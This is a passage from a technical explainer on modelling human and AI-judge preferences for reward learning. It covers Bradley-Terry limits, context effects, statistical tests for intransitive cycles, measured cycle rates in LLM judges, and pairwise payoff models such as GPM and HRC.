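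Hidden groups of users can also make Bradley-Terry scores depend on which responses the data contain, even if every user follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user. Raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two responses gets the higher score, although the payoff between those two stays the same, close to zero.

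### What anonymous pairs leave undetermined

Populations with different rankings can produce the same payoffs. If half the labellers rank the responses A, B, C and half rank them C, B, A, every pair splits evenly. The same happens if all six possible rankings are equally common. But if labellers pick the best of the three, nobody in the first population picks B, while a third of the second does.

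Least squares correctly returns 0 for every pair in both populations. The difference between the populations matters when a developer has other questions, such as which two answers to offer side by side. Offering A and C gives everyone in the first population their favourite, but only two thirds of the second.

*Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with six language models, a to f. In one population, 60% of users rank them from a to f and 40% rank them from f to a. In another, ten different rankings are equally common. In both, the model earlier in the alphabet wins each pairwise comparison 60% of the time, so a Bradley-Terry leaderboard puts a, b and c on top. Those three include every user's favourite in the second population, but they are the bottom three for 40% of the first. The paper proposes asking each user to compare several models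 and analysing the answers together, which reveals factions that single comparisons don't show.

A 2026 result from MIT shows how general the problem is. Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Correlated Reward Models*, assume that each person's utilities for n items come from a joint normal distribution. The items have different means, and their utilities can be correlated, so that people who like one item also tend to like, or to dislike, another. The chance that a random person prefers i to j is then

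Φ((μ_i − μ_j)/s_ij),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, μ_i is the mean utility of item i, and s_ij is the standard deviation of the difference between the two utilities. Win rates therefore reveal only the ratio of the mean gap to its spread. With three items, the model has four free parameters once the scale is fixed, but there are only three win rates to estimate them from. The paper proves that for any number of items from three upwards, infinitely many combinations of means and correlations fit the same pairwise data.

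Three-way choices supply what is missing. Whenever j beats k, either j is the best of the three or the ranking is i, j, k, so

P(i, j, k) = P(j beats k) − P(j is best of the three).

Together, best-of-three choices and pairwise win rates give the probability of every ranking of three items. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues prove that these probabilities determine all the means and correlations, for any number of items. The proof depends on the normal distribution. The sample size needed for their guarantee contains a factor of 1/γ²⁴, where γ is the probability of the rarest ranking of three items. Even in the best case, with γ = 1/6, this factor is about 5 × 10¹⁸.

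The method does much better in practice than this guarantee suggests. In one test, a model saw how a user ranked four items and predicted the user's choice between two others. On simulated data with equal means and strong correlations, the normal model was right 79% of the time when trained on three-way choices and 50% when trained on pairs. On real ratings of films, jokes and sushi, three-way data again helped the normal model, but the gain over a logistic model with one score per item was at most about two percentage points. Some items are more popular than others, and a single score captures that. The correlations mattered more for choosing a menu. For a two-item sushi menu, the logistic model picked two kinds of tuna, while the model trained on three-way choices picked tuna and sea urchin, because people who like sea urchin tend to like tuna less.

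Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, reach a similar conclusion for users who score responses by a weighted sum of features. If half the users have one set of weights and half have the exact opposite, users split evenly on every pair of responses, whatever the weights are. One best-of-three choice per user is enough to recover the distribution of weights, given unlimited users and enough variety in the responses.

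Pairs can also reveal more if the same people label them twice. In the running table, 80% of labellers prefer A to B, which could mean that 80% of them always do, or that each of them does so 80% of the time. Two randomly chosen labellers disagree 32% of the time in both cases. If one labeller is asked twice, the two answers never differ in the first case and differ 32% of the time in the second. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that twice the gap between these two disagreement rates equals the variance of preferences between people, which is 0.64 in the first case and 0 in the second. The formula assumes that the second answer does not depend on the first, so labellers who remember their earlier choice would make this variance look larger than it is.

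Forced choices also hide people who have no preference. An even split could come from two opposed camps, from labellers who each waver, or from labellers who see no difference and pick at random. Allowing "no preference" as an answer identifies the last group. All three cases have a payoff of 0, but a developer might personalise the answers in the first, collect more labels in the second and leave the question open in the third.

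### Other responses on the screen

The choice between two responses can also change when a third is on display. Research in marketing and psychology has documented three such effects:

- In the attraction effect, or decoy effect, an option gains appeal when a clearly inferior version of it is also on offer.
- In the compromise effect, a middle option gains appeal when more extreme ones appear on either side.
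- In the similarity effect, an option loses appeal when a similar one is present.

These findings do not establish how strong the effects are when labellers rank chatbot answers.

Suppose labellers are indifferent between A and B, but prefer A 60% of the time when a worse copy of A is also shown. The payoff of A against B is then 0 without the copy and 0.2 with it. A payoff function that takes only the prompt and two responses can represent a preference cycle among three responses, because each pair is a different input. But here the input is the same in both cases, so the function must return the same number, however large the network and however many labels it trains on. If half of the labels come from each case, least squares converges to 0.1, which is wrong for both.

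Context dependence matters for datasets like InstructGPT's, where the developer cut longer rankings into pairs. When a pair comes from a ranking of nine, the labeller was also looking at seven other responses. Cutting out pairs is harmless only if labellers who saw just those two responses would prefer each one as often as labellers who saw the full set. *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (Li, Nicholls and colleagues, 2026) defines context-independent preference this way, for sets of any size. The Plackett-Luce model satisfies this condition. It extends Bradley-Terry to rankings by choosing the best response, then the best of the rest, and so on. Developers who fit Bradley-Terry scores to pairs cut from rankings tacitly assume something like this condition.

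The paper's own model does not satisfy the definition. It allows labellers to have no opinion about some pairs, and it assumes that they choose at random among the rankings that fit the opinions they do have. Suppose a labeller thinks A is better than C and has no other opinion. The rankings ABC, ACB and BAC all fit. A comes before B in two of the three, so pairs taken from these rankings give A a payoff of 1/3 against B. If shown only A and B, the same labeller would choose at random, for a payoff of 0. Adding C therefore raises A's payoff against B.

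A set-based model avoids the problem by making the whole display an input. In the network introduced by Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *DeepHalo*, the utility of response a in a displayed set S is a sum:

u_a(S) = v_a(∅) + Σ v_a({k}) + Σ v_a({k,l}) + …

The first term is a's utility on its own, the next terms are the effects of each other response in S, and the remaining terms are the joint effects of two or more other responses. The chance of choosing a is e^(u_a(S)) divided by the sum of e^(u_k(S)) over all responses k in S. In the example above, setting v_A({D}) = 0.41, where D is the worse copy of A, raises the odds of A over B from 1 to 1.5 whenever D is present. A negative term of the same kind represents the similarity effect. The compromise effect requires a positive joint term, because the middle option gains only when both extremes are present.

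When only two responses are shown, the sum reduces to a response's own utility plus the effect of its opponent. These terms can reproduce any table of win probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, including the cyclic table in the running example, so the set-based model extends the pairwise one. The number of terms grows quickly with the size of the set. In a set of nine, each response has 256 terms, only nine of which involve at most one other response.

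DeepHalo keeps the interactions manageable by building them up in layers. The network turns each response into a vector. Each layer then averages information from all the vectors into a summary of the set and uses the summary to adjust every vector. The first layer captures the effects of single responses, and each further layer adds the joint effects of groups one response larger, so the developer can limit the group size by choosing the number of layers. Shuffling the responses only shuffles the outputs, so the network cannot represent a position effect, and the developer still has to randomise the display order.

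Such a model can learn these effects only if the data show the same responses alongside different alternatives. Even then, a model that sees the whole set may not use it well. *When Should Decision Models Compare Candidates?* (Li, Shi et al., 2026) compares models that score each candidate separately with models that read all candidates together. On one benchmark's selection task, the separate models were 62.6% accurate and the joint models 41.6%, partly because the joint models were sensitive to the position of the candidates. The joint models did better at deciding whether any available tool could handle a request, with 75.9% against 60.9%. The joint models learned to use relationships between candidates after training on examples where changing a third candidate reversed the correct choice between the other two.

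A pairwise payoff function fitted to labels from larger displays still converges to the average payoff over the displays in the data. Whether this average is useful depends on how the developer will use the estimate. If the developer will only use it to compare two responses at a time, they can avoid the problem by collecting labels from displays of two. If users will choose from a longer list, the labels should come from similar lists, though the payoffs can still change depending on what else is on the list.

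## Testing comparison data for cycles

Most preference datasets cannot reveal a cycle because they contain only one pair of responses for each prompt. A score model can match any win rate on an isolated pair by adjusting the gap between the two scores. The data can conflict with the model only when the comparisons form a closed loop. The simplest loop consists of all three pairs among the same three responses, and each pair needs several labels to distinguish a conflict from noise.

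### Which data can show a cycle

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a dataset of 40,476 samples. Each has two responses from different models and labels from three to five annotators, so there are repeated labels but no triangles. The dataset also keeps only the three labels that agree most, which would distort a test even if there were triangles. If five people each choose between two responses and the dataset keeps only the majority's labels, a response that 60% of people prefer wins 68% of the time, and its log-odds rise from 0.41 to 0.77.

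Having several comparisons per question does not help test for cycles if the comparisons come from scores. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons of answers to about 300,000 questions. Its largest source is comments on Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it has more votes despite appearing later. Because the preferred comment always has more votes, these labels cannot form a cycle, even if the readers' preferences do.

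Developers may also remove cycles before releasing their data. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a cleaning process that corrects or down-weights labels when they form cycles that contradict a trusted reward model. A test on the cleaned data would then find fewer cycles than the original labels contained.

A developer who wants to test for cycles will usually have to collect new labels by choosing some prompts, taking three responses to each, and having many people compare every pair. Both the display order and the assignment of labellers to pairs should be random, since either can create a cycle by itself if it isn't.

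### The triangle test

Under a Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds around a triangle sum to zero. The test checks whether their sum S is further from zero than chance would explain. With n independent labels on each pair,

standard error of S = √(Σ 1/(n·p(1 − p))),

where the sum runs over the three pairs and p is each pair's win rate. In the running table S is 1.99. With 100 labels per pair the standard error is 0.38, so z = 1.99/0.38 = 5.2, which is far too large to be chance. With 10 labels per pair z is only 1.7, short of the usual threshold of 1.96. If one response wins every comparison in a pair, its log-odds are infinite, and a common fix is to add half a win to each side.

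The sum is also the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two possible cycles. Suppose three different people each answer one question: A or B, B or C, C or A. In the running table, their answers form the cycle A over B over C over A with probability 0.80 × 0.60 × 0.55 = 26.4%, and the reverse cycle with probability 0.20 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 3.6%. The ratio is 7.3, which is e^1.99. Under a Bradley-Terry model, the two directions are equally likely. So when each pair has a single label, the evidence lies in the direction of the cycles. Their presence means little, since three coin flips produce a cycle 25% of the time.

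The formula assumes independent labels, which fails if the same people judge all three pairs. In the running table's population, where everyone has a consistent ranking, 100 people judging all three pairs would give a standard error of 0.12 instead of 0.38. Anyone who agrees with two of the three steps in the cycle must disagree with the third, so much of the noise cancels. Resampling whole labellers, keeping each person's answers together, is the safe way to get the standard error.

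### When a misfit is a cycle

A large z rejects the Bradley-Terry model, but the preferences may still be transitive, as in the earlier example with win rates of 80%, 80% and 90%. A cycle requires all three win rates to be on the same side of 50%, so the evidence for a cycle is only as strong as the evidence from the closest pair. In the running table with 100 labels per pair, the data reject Bradley-Terry at z = 5.2 but leave real doubt about whether there is a cycle, because C beats A by only 55 to 45, which is one standard error from an even split.

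A simple rule is to report a cycle only if each of its three wins passes a one-sided test at the 5% level. The table gives the approximate number of labels per pair needed for an 80% chance of success.

| Win rates (a over b, b over c, c over a) | Sum of log-odds | Labels to reject Bradley-Terry | Labels to establish a cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80%, 60%, 55% (running table) | 1.99 | 29 | 620 |
| 67%, 67%, 67% (three equal groups) | 2.08 | 25 | 82 |
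| 55%, 52%, 51% | 0.32 | 920 | 15,500 |
| 80%, 80%, 10% | 0.58 | 560 | no cycle |

Cycles are hardest to test for when preferences are nearly even. If all three pairs are exactly even, the observed majorities form a cycle a quarter of the time, ignoring ties, no matter how many labels there are. But ignoring a cycle that takes 15,500 labels per pair to confirm does little harm.

Testing many triangles creates false alarms. Ten responses contain 120 triangles, so at the 5% level about six would fail the test even if a Bradley-Terry model were true. Dividing the 5% level by 120 to correct for this raises the threshold for z to about 3.5, and the running table would need about 70 labels per pair instead of 29. A developer who only wants to know whether the model fails somewhere can instead add up z² over many prompts. Each prompt adds about 1 on average if Bradley-Terry holds, while a prompt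 like the running table adds about 3.7, even with 10 labels per pair.

### Splitting the log-odds

For more than three responses, it helps to have one measure of how cyclic the whole table is. HodgeRank, which Jiang and colleagues introduced in 2011, fits score differences to the log-odds by least squares and treats the residual as the cyclic part. If the data cover every pair equally, each response's score is its average log-odds, as in the method of Frauen and colleagues. In a triangle, the cyclic part is one third of S on each pair.

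| Pair | Log-odds | Score part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1.386 | 0.722 | 0.664 |
| B over C | 0.405 | −0.259 | 0.664 |
| C over A | 0.201 | −0.463 | 0.664 |
| Sum of squares | 2.126 | 0.803 | 1.323 |

The two parts are orthogonal, so their squares add up to the total. The cyclic part accounts for 1.323/2.126 = 62% of that total, compared with 1.3% in the transitive 80–80–90 example.

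For three responses, this share can sometimes show whether there is a cycle. If there is a cycle, all three log-odds have the same sign and the share is at least one third. If there is no cycle, the share is at most two thirds. A share below one third therefore rules out a cycle, and a share above two thirds guarantees one. The running table's share is 62%, so one has to check the individual pairs.

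These limits apply to the true log-odds. In estimates, noise inflates the cyclic share because most of a table's dimensions are cyclic. For ten responses, 36 of the 45 dimensions are cyclic, so if the responses are all evenly matched, the estimated share will average 80% from noise alone. The estimated share therefore needs a significance test. A likelihood-ratio test can check all the triangles at once by comparing the Bradley-Terry model with a model that fits each pair's log-odds separately. For ten responses, this test has 36 degrees of freedom.

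A third part, called the harmonic part, can appear only when some pairs have no labels. For example, four responses compared only in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D, D with A) form no triangles, but their log-odds can still have a nonzero sum around the ring.

### A Bayesian version

Okahara and colleagues turn the decomposition into a statistical model in which each pair's log-odds is the sum of a score difference, a cyclic part, and the effect of any recorded features of the pair. Features of the pair itself, such as an imbalance in display order, can explain a cycle, but features of a single response, such as its length, cannot because they only add another score difference.

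The cyclic part has a "horseshoe" prior, which pulls most cyclic patterns close to zero but lets a few remain large if the data strongly support them. One model can therefore handle both transitive and cyclic data. A sampling algorithm draws many tables of log-odds that are plausible given the labels, and the share of these tables without a cycle is the posterior probability of transitivity. When i beats j and j beats k in a table, the three form a cycle if the sum around the triangle exceeds the combined log-odds of those two wins. The running table has a cycle because 1.99 is more than 1.39 + 0.41 ≈ 1.79.

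With 100 labels per pair and flat, independent priors on the win rates, the probability that the running table contains this cycle would be about 82%. The horseshoe prior would probably give a lower figure, because it favours small cyclic parts. Either probability is more useful than simply rejecting Bradley-Terry, because an exact Bradley-Terry model already has a posterior probability of zero under a continuous prior.

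The method also limits the expected error rate among the preferences it reports. In the same example, the posterior probabilities are nearly 100% for A over B, 98% for B over C and 84% for C over A. Reporting all three gives an expected error rate of 6%, and reporting only the first two gives 1%. At a 5% limit, the method would therefore not report a preference between C and A. It would also put all three items in one block without ranking them.

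Okahara and colleagues tested the model on dominance contests between animals, not on preference labels. They also warn that it cannot recover a missing comparison. If nobody compares C with A, the posterior for that pair comes from the model's assumptions, and so does any conclusion about a cycle.

### Comparing predictions on held-out labels

None of these calculations work when nearly every response is new and has one label. In that case, a developer can train a score model and a pair model on the same comparisons and see which predicts held-out labels better.

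In the running table with equal comparisons, the average squared loss is 0.863 for the correct payoffs and about 0.954 for the best Bradley-Terry fit. Around 150 held-out labels are enough to put this difference two standard errors above zero, if the fitted models are close to their large-sample limits. The payoffs predict 65% of winners correctly, and the Bradley-Terry scores predict 55%. Even a perfect model cannot do better than 65% here, so low accuracy alone does not indicate a bad fit.

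Holding out whole prompts is the fairest test if the developer will use the model on new prompts. This test works only for networks, not for a table with a separately fitted payoff for each pair.

A better score for the pair model does not prove that there are cycles. Its advantage could come from transitive preferences that break Good's rule, from display order, or from a better-trained network. If the pair model scores worse, there may still be cycles, because it may have overfitted. One way to test for cycles is to collect fresh labels on triples that the pair model predicts to be cyclic, since the labels that suggested a cycle should not also be used to test for it.

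### Cycles in human choices

In 1969, Amos Tversky tested for cycles in individual choices by offering people gambles in which a slightly larger prize came with a slightly lower chance of winning. Some participants chose the larger prize when two gambles were close but the better chance when they were far apart, so their choices formed a cycle. He had screened participants for this tendency, so the experiment shows that such cycles occur but not how common they are.

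Michel Regenwetter and colleagues later criticised the way researchers had counted violations. Cyclic triples in raw choices can come from noise, and Okahara and colleagues cite their work for the point that the count need not rise as preferences move further from transitivity. A person's ranking may also change from one occasion to the next. Any single ranking agrees with at most two of the statements "A over B", "B over C" and "C over A", so any mixture of rankings satisfies

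P(A,B) + P(B,C) + P(C,A) ≤ 2.

The running table's sum is 1.95, just inside the limit. Regenwetter and colleagues tested such restrictions, properly accounting for sampling error, and found that most of the data they examined were compatible with varying but consistent rankings.

The economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Michele Garagnani added response times in 2022, since people tend to decide more slowly when they value two options about equally. They concluded that noise could not explain all the violations of transitivity. Individual cycles are most likely real but uncommon. These findings do not establish how often combining individual preferences produces a cycle in the population as a whole.

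Evidence about human preferences between chatbot answers is less direct. Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, trained five reward models on human ratings from the HelpSteer2 dataset, one each for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. They counted one response as beating another if at least three of the five models scored it higher. They compared 20 responses per prompt this way and found a cycle for 57% of prompts.

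That figure is high partly because 20 responses contain 1,140 triples. Even if only one triple in a thousand were cyclic, the average prompt would have more than one cycle. The reward models also agreed with held-out human ratings only 59% to 78% of the time. So the result shows that combining several reasonable criteria by majority vote often produces cycles somewhere among many responses, but it does not measure how often people's own votes would produce them.

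### Cycles in AI judges' choices

More measurements exist for language models acting as judges. The most detailed are in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025), which had two OpenAI models compare chatbots' answers to the instructions in AlpacaEval, a chatbot benchmark. For each set of three chatbots, the researchers showed the judge each pair of answers twice in each order and averaged its preferences. Jahan and colleagues tested judges on long-form questions, and *Pairwise or Pointwise?* used UltraFeedback.

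| Judge | Share of violations | Source |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% | Xu and colleagues |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% | Xu and colleagues |
| Llama 3 8B | 10.8% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.6% | *Pairwise or Pointwise?* |
| GPT-4o | 4.7% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Llama 4 Scout | 12.2% | Jahan and colleagues |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.3% | Jahan and colleagues |

The rates are not strictly comparable because the studies count differently. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* records a violation whenever a judge prefers A to B and B to C but does not prefer A to C, which may include ties. Jahan and colleagues call a triple untestable if the answer that appears in both of the first two comparisons wins both, because the third choice can no longer complete a cycle. Exclusions like this can change the rate considerably. For example, coin flips produce cycles in 25% of all triples,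 but in 50% of those left after removing every triple in which the first two choices already rule out a cycle.

GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate is close to the 25% expected from coin flips. Xu and colleagues found that display order changed its preference in at least one of the three comparisons on over 96% of instructions, so it was barely responding to the content. GPT-4-Turbo's rate was much lower, at 4.0% when the three chatbots differed clearly in quality and 8.5% when they were close, as one would expect if many violations come from near-ties.

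Display order explains only part of GPT-4-Turbo's violations. Averaging over both orders reduced them by 17% to 44% compared with using a random order, but some remained on instructions where order made no difference to any of the three choices. Asking the judge to reason step by step made it less sensitive to order but led to more cycles. Letting it declare ties also led to more cycles.

When the researchers averaged GPT-4-Turbo's preferences over all instructions to get overall win rates, there were no cycles among the 1,140 possible triples of 20 chatbots. Milder violations of the Bradley-Terry model remained, and only 20% of the chatbots kept the same rank whichever of the 20 served as the common opponent. A leaderboard can therefore look transitive even when the judge's preferences on individual prompts are intransitive. Individual prompts matter for training because the language model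 has to choose a response to each one.

These judges date from 2023 to 2025, and current models may behave differently. Their cycle rates also do not carry over to people. In both cases where two models from the same developer took the same test, the stronger model was more consistent (GPT-4-Turbo compared with GPT-3.5-Turbo, and Llama 3 70B compared with Llama 3 8B). But accuracy does not guarantee consistency, since Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest cycle rate on long-form questions even though it matched human preferences about as often as Llama 4 Scout did (68%).

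### One ranking or several

A judge's cycles could also come from switching between rankings, just as a population's cycles can come from members with different rankings. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for such switching in seven open-weight models with 7 to 35 billion parameters. Each model compared every pair among 50 items in four tasks: which joke is funnier, which person to sacrifice in a runaway-car dilemma, which US city is larger, and which isotope has the longer half-life. The researchers repeated every comparison with four prompt wordings and in both orders.

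The first test checked whether any single set of scores could explain the choices. It measured how far the win rates fell short of strong transitivity, averaged over triples, and compared this shortfall with those in 1,000 simulated datasets. In the simulations, a pair's win rate could be any increasing function of the difference between the two items' Borda scores. The real shortfalls were larger than the simulated ones even when the wording and order were fixed, and every such test was significant at the 5% level.

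Rejecting strong transitivity does not establish a cycle, and some statistically significant departures from it were tiny. The typical excess shortfall was 0.09 for OLMo 3 7B on the car dilemmas but 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on city populations. The simulation also uses Borda scores in place of the true scores, an approximation that works best when the scores are close together.

The researchers then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry score lists. For each comparison, the model picks one list at random and uses its scores to choose between the two items, though occasionally it chooses by coin flip instead. To test the mixture, they held out all labels on a fifth of the pairs at a time. In most cases, it predicted these labels at least as well as a single score list did. The improvement was largest on half-lives and car dilemmas, and there was little or none on jokes and city populations.

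The same method found several rankings in people's votes on the car dilemmas. The largest component, with 59% of the weight, favored saving children and pregnant women. Another, with 26%, favored saving doctors and executives at their expense, and a single list of scores would have blended the two rankings.

Chawla and colleagues compared the mixture only with single-score models, so a different non-transitive model might predict just as well. The number of components is also weaker evidence than the predictions. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five components for city populations, even though mixtures helped little overall on that task.

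Some of the rankings are mistakes. DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver, the 19th largest US city, third among the 50 cities in two of its components and 41st in its main one. Triples that included Denver violated strong transitivity 13.8% of the time, compared with an average of 5.7%. If mistakes like this create a cycle in a judge's labels, a pairwise payoff function will reproduce the cycle, so the developer would do better to correct the judge.

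## Choosing a function class for pairwise payoffs

Before fitting payoffs, a developer has to choose a function class. A larger class can represent more patterns of preference, including cycles, but it usually needs more labels, as the earlier error bounds suggest. Some classes also take far more compute to run.

A developer can model the payoff as the difference between two responses' scores, or give each response a vector and combine the two vectors with an antisymmetric formula. The developer can also add such a formula to a score difference, or use a network that reads both responses together. The table compares these options for ten responses to one prompt.

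| Function class | Free numbers | Network passes | What it can represent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score difference | 9 | 10 | Rankings that obey Good's rule |
| Two-dimensional vectors | 17 | 10 | Simple cycles |
| Score plus two-dimensional vectors | 24 | 10 | Simple cycles within a wider ranking |
| Six-dimensional vectors | 39 | 10 | More complicated cycles |
| Both responses read together | 45 | 90 | Any table |

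The free numbers are those needed to describe all 45 win probabilities if each response has its own score or vector. Labellers have to compare at least as many pairs as there are free numbers to determine them. The counts are only a rough guide for networks, which share parameters across responses.

### Payoffs from vectors

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, introduced the General Preference Model (GPM). A language model reads the prompt and one response and turns them into a vector. In the simplest version the vectors have two coordinates, and the log-odds that a beats b are

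s(a,b) = a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

Swapping a and b flips the sign, so the model is antisymmetric by construction. The win probability is σ(s) and the payoff is tanh(s/2).

This formula includes the Bradley-Terry model as a special case. If every response has a vector of the form (r, 1), then

s(a,b) = r(a)·1 − 1·r(b) = r(a) − r(b).

Other vectors produce cycles. For vectors of length 1, s(a,b) is the sine of the angle from a to b, measured anticlockwise. If A is at 0°, B at 120° and C at 240°, the angles from A to B, B to C and C to A are all 120°. The log-odds s is then sin 120° = 0.866 for each pair, so A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each with probability σ(0.866) = 0.70.

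The win probability of 0.70 depends on the scale of s. GPM multiplies s by a factor that the network computes from the prompt, and during training it also divides s by 0.1. That division alone would raise the win probabilities for the same three vectors to 0.9998.

Longer vectors consist of several pairs of coordinates. Each pair adds a term to the log-odds, with a weight that depends on the prompt. Zhang and colleagues prove that vectors with enough coordinates can reproduce any table of log-odds, and ten coordinates suffice for ten responses.

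Two coordinates are enough for the running table if the vectors can have any length. For example, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1.39) and C = (−0.29, −0.20) give log-odds of about 1.39, 0.41 and 0.20. But GPM normally fixes the length at 1 to keep training stable. In a cycle of two-dimensional unit vectors, the largest log-odds must be smaller than the sum of the other two. In the running table, 1.39 is larger than 0.41 + 0.20, so unit vectors need four coordinates.

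Two-dimensional vectors also carry an assumption of their own. Good's rule constrains every three responses, while the two-dimensional formula constrains every four:

s(D,A)·s(B,C) + s(D,B)·s(C,A) + s(D,C)·s(A,B) = 0.

If A, B and C form a cycle, then s(A,B), s(B,C) and s(C,A) are all positive. A fourth response D therefore cannot beat all three, because the left side of the equation would be positive. This is a serious limitation, since a prompt can easily have one clearly good answer and several mediocre ones that form a cycle.

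The same idea works when each response is described by a list of known features. *Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (2026) models the preference between two feature vectors with a low-rank antisymmetric matrix. With 100 features, an unrestricted antisymmetric matrix has 4,950 free parameters, while one of rank 2 has 197. The rank-2 matrix allows simple cycles with roughly twice as many parameters as a linear score, which has about 100.

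No formula can recover distinctions that the vectors have lost. If a network gives A, B and C the same vector, all payoffs among them are zero. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) makes the more general point that a coarse representation can hide a cycle that a more detailed one can reveal, but that no score can fit.

### Adding a cyclic term to a score

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, address the problem of the dominant response by keeping a separate score. Their Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC) computes the log-odds as

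s(a,b) = r(a) − r(b) + c(a,b),

where c is a GPM term with unit vectors. If the weight on c is 1, the cyclic term always lies between −1 and 1. Giving D a score 2 points above A, B and C then guarantees it a win probability of at least 73% against each, whatever cycle they form.

HRC can also fit the running table with only two coordinates in its cyclic term. Its scores can equal the score part of the HodgeRank split described earlier, leaving a cyclic part of 0.664 on each pair. Three unit vectors 120 degrees apart produce this cyclic part when the weight is 0.77. This construction works for any three responses because the cyclic part of a triangle is always equal on its three pairs.

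Huang and colleagues also argue that adding coordinates to GPM does not reliably replace a score. They prove that four coordinates can represent a cycle and a response that beats all its members, but that for any fixed number of coordinates, some cycle rules out such a response. The second proof holds the cycle's vectors fixed, whereas training could rearrange them, and their own four-coordinate construction works for a cycle of any length. The separate score is better understood as a convenience, since it lets the network learn an overall ranking without encoding it in angles.

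The cyclic term in a trained HRC model can also contain ranking information, so the model's two parts don't measure how cyclic preferences are. The term is free of ranking information only if the vectors average to zero. In one trained model they averaged (0.13, −0.51), so the term also gave some responses a general advantage over others. A developer can measure how cyclic the predictions are by applying the HodgeRank split to the predicted log-odds.

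### Reading both responses together

A joint reader takes the prompt and both responses as a single input and returns one number. It can represent any pattern of preferences and compare the responses in detail. Suppose two solutions to an algebra problem first differ at the fourth line. A joint reader can find that line and check only that step. A score model scores each solution separately and may give both nearly the same score.

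*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compares a Bradley-Terry score model with a joint reader, both trained from the same base model on the same preference data. It tests them on RewardBench, a benchmark of pairs in which one response is known to be better.

| Base model | Method | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
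|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | Score | 95.0% | 40.8% | 81.2% | 74.2% |
| Gemma-2B | Joint reader | 96.0% | 40.5% | 82.8% | 80.7% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Score | 99.4% | 65.0% | 87.7% | 87.8% |
| LLaMA3-8B | Joint reader | 98.9% | 65.2% | 89.5% | 94.8% |

The joint reader was 6.5 to 7 points more accurate on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, and about equally accurate elsewhere. Ye and colleagues had tuned the data and training settings mainly for the score model, so the comparison probably does not favour the joint reader. They suggest that the joint reader may generalise better to unfamiliar tasks, since the training data contained little mathematics or code.

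This result does not show that preferences are cyclic. The benchmark tests whether a model can pick the better of two responses, and the correct answers do not form cycles, so a score function could in principle get every pair right. The joint reader's advantage must come from how it learns or from the information available to it. Direct comparison of content is a natural explanation, because the gain appeared in mathematics and code, where one wrong step can decide which response is better.

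However, joint reading did worse than separate scoring in the tool-selection test described earlier. Where separate scoring does worse, better data may close the gap. A score model that Zhang and colleagues trained on a different dataset, starting from the slightly newer Llama 3.1 8B, reached 96.5% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs.

### What each option costs to run

A score model, GPM or HRC needs K passes through the network for K responses, because it processes each response once. Comparing two responses afterwards takes only a few multiplications. A joint reader needs K(K−1) passes if it processes each pair in both orders. For 100 responses, that is 9,900 passes instead of 100, and each pass is longer because the input contains two responses.

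The difference in computation matters most in reinforcement learning, where the system has to judge new responses at every step. If it samples eight responses per prompt, a model that reads two responses together needs 56 passes, one for each ordered pair, while a vector model needs eight. *IRPM* (2026) cites the computation required for pairwise judging during training as its reason for building AI judges that score responses separately.

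A developer can compare only some of the pairs. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) schedules comparisons in rounds, as in a Swiss chess tournament, and pairs candidates with similar records. This cuts the number of comparisons for eight candidates from 28 to 20. For 100 candidates, the same rule would cut it from 4,950 to at most 450. The method then fits Bradley-Terry scores to the results, so its final output is a ranking even if the judge's choices contain cycles.

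Score models can also rate a single candidate, which is useful for filtering out poor outputs, while a pairwise model needs something to compare it with (*Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling*, 2026). This advantage is limited because scores trained on comparisons within a prompt are not comparable across prompts, so a fixed threshold can correspond to different levels of quality for different prompts. Comparing every candidate with a fixed reference answer avoids this problem and works with either kind of model.

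### Benchmark results for vector models

Zhang and colleagues first tested whether GPM can learn cycles. They took responses that annotators had rated on several criteria and changed the criterion from pair to pair. For example, A might beat B on honesty, B might beat C on helpfulness, and C might beat A on honesty. GPM predicted 100% of these preferences correctly, while the Bradley-Terry model predicted 50% to 63%. A ranking can get at most two of the three preferences in a three-way cycle right. They measured accuracy on the same small datasets they used for training, though with different comparison pairs. The test shows that GPM can represent cycles, but it does not measure how often people's preferences form them.

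The differences are smaller on ordinary benchmarks. Zhang et al. and Huang et al. both trained on a public dataset of about 80,000 preference pairs from Skywork, a Chinese AI developer. The table gives average accuracy at the best vector size each group tried.

| Benchmark | Base model | Tested by | Score | GPM | HRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Gemma-2B | Zhang and colleagues | 74.9% | 82.3% | – |
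| RewardBench | Gemma-2B | Huang and colleagues | 79.8% | 81.0% | 82.2% |
| RewardBench | Llama 3.1 8B | Zhang and colleagues | 90.6% | 91.9% | – |
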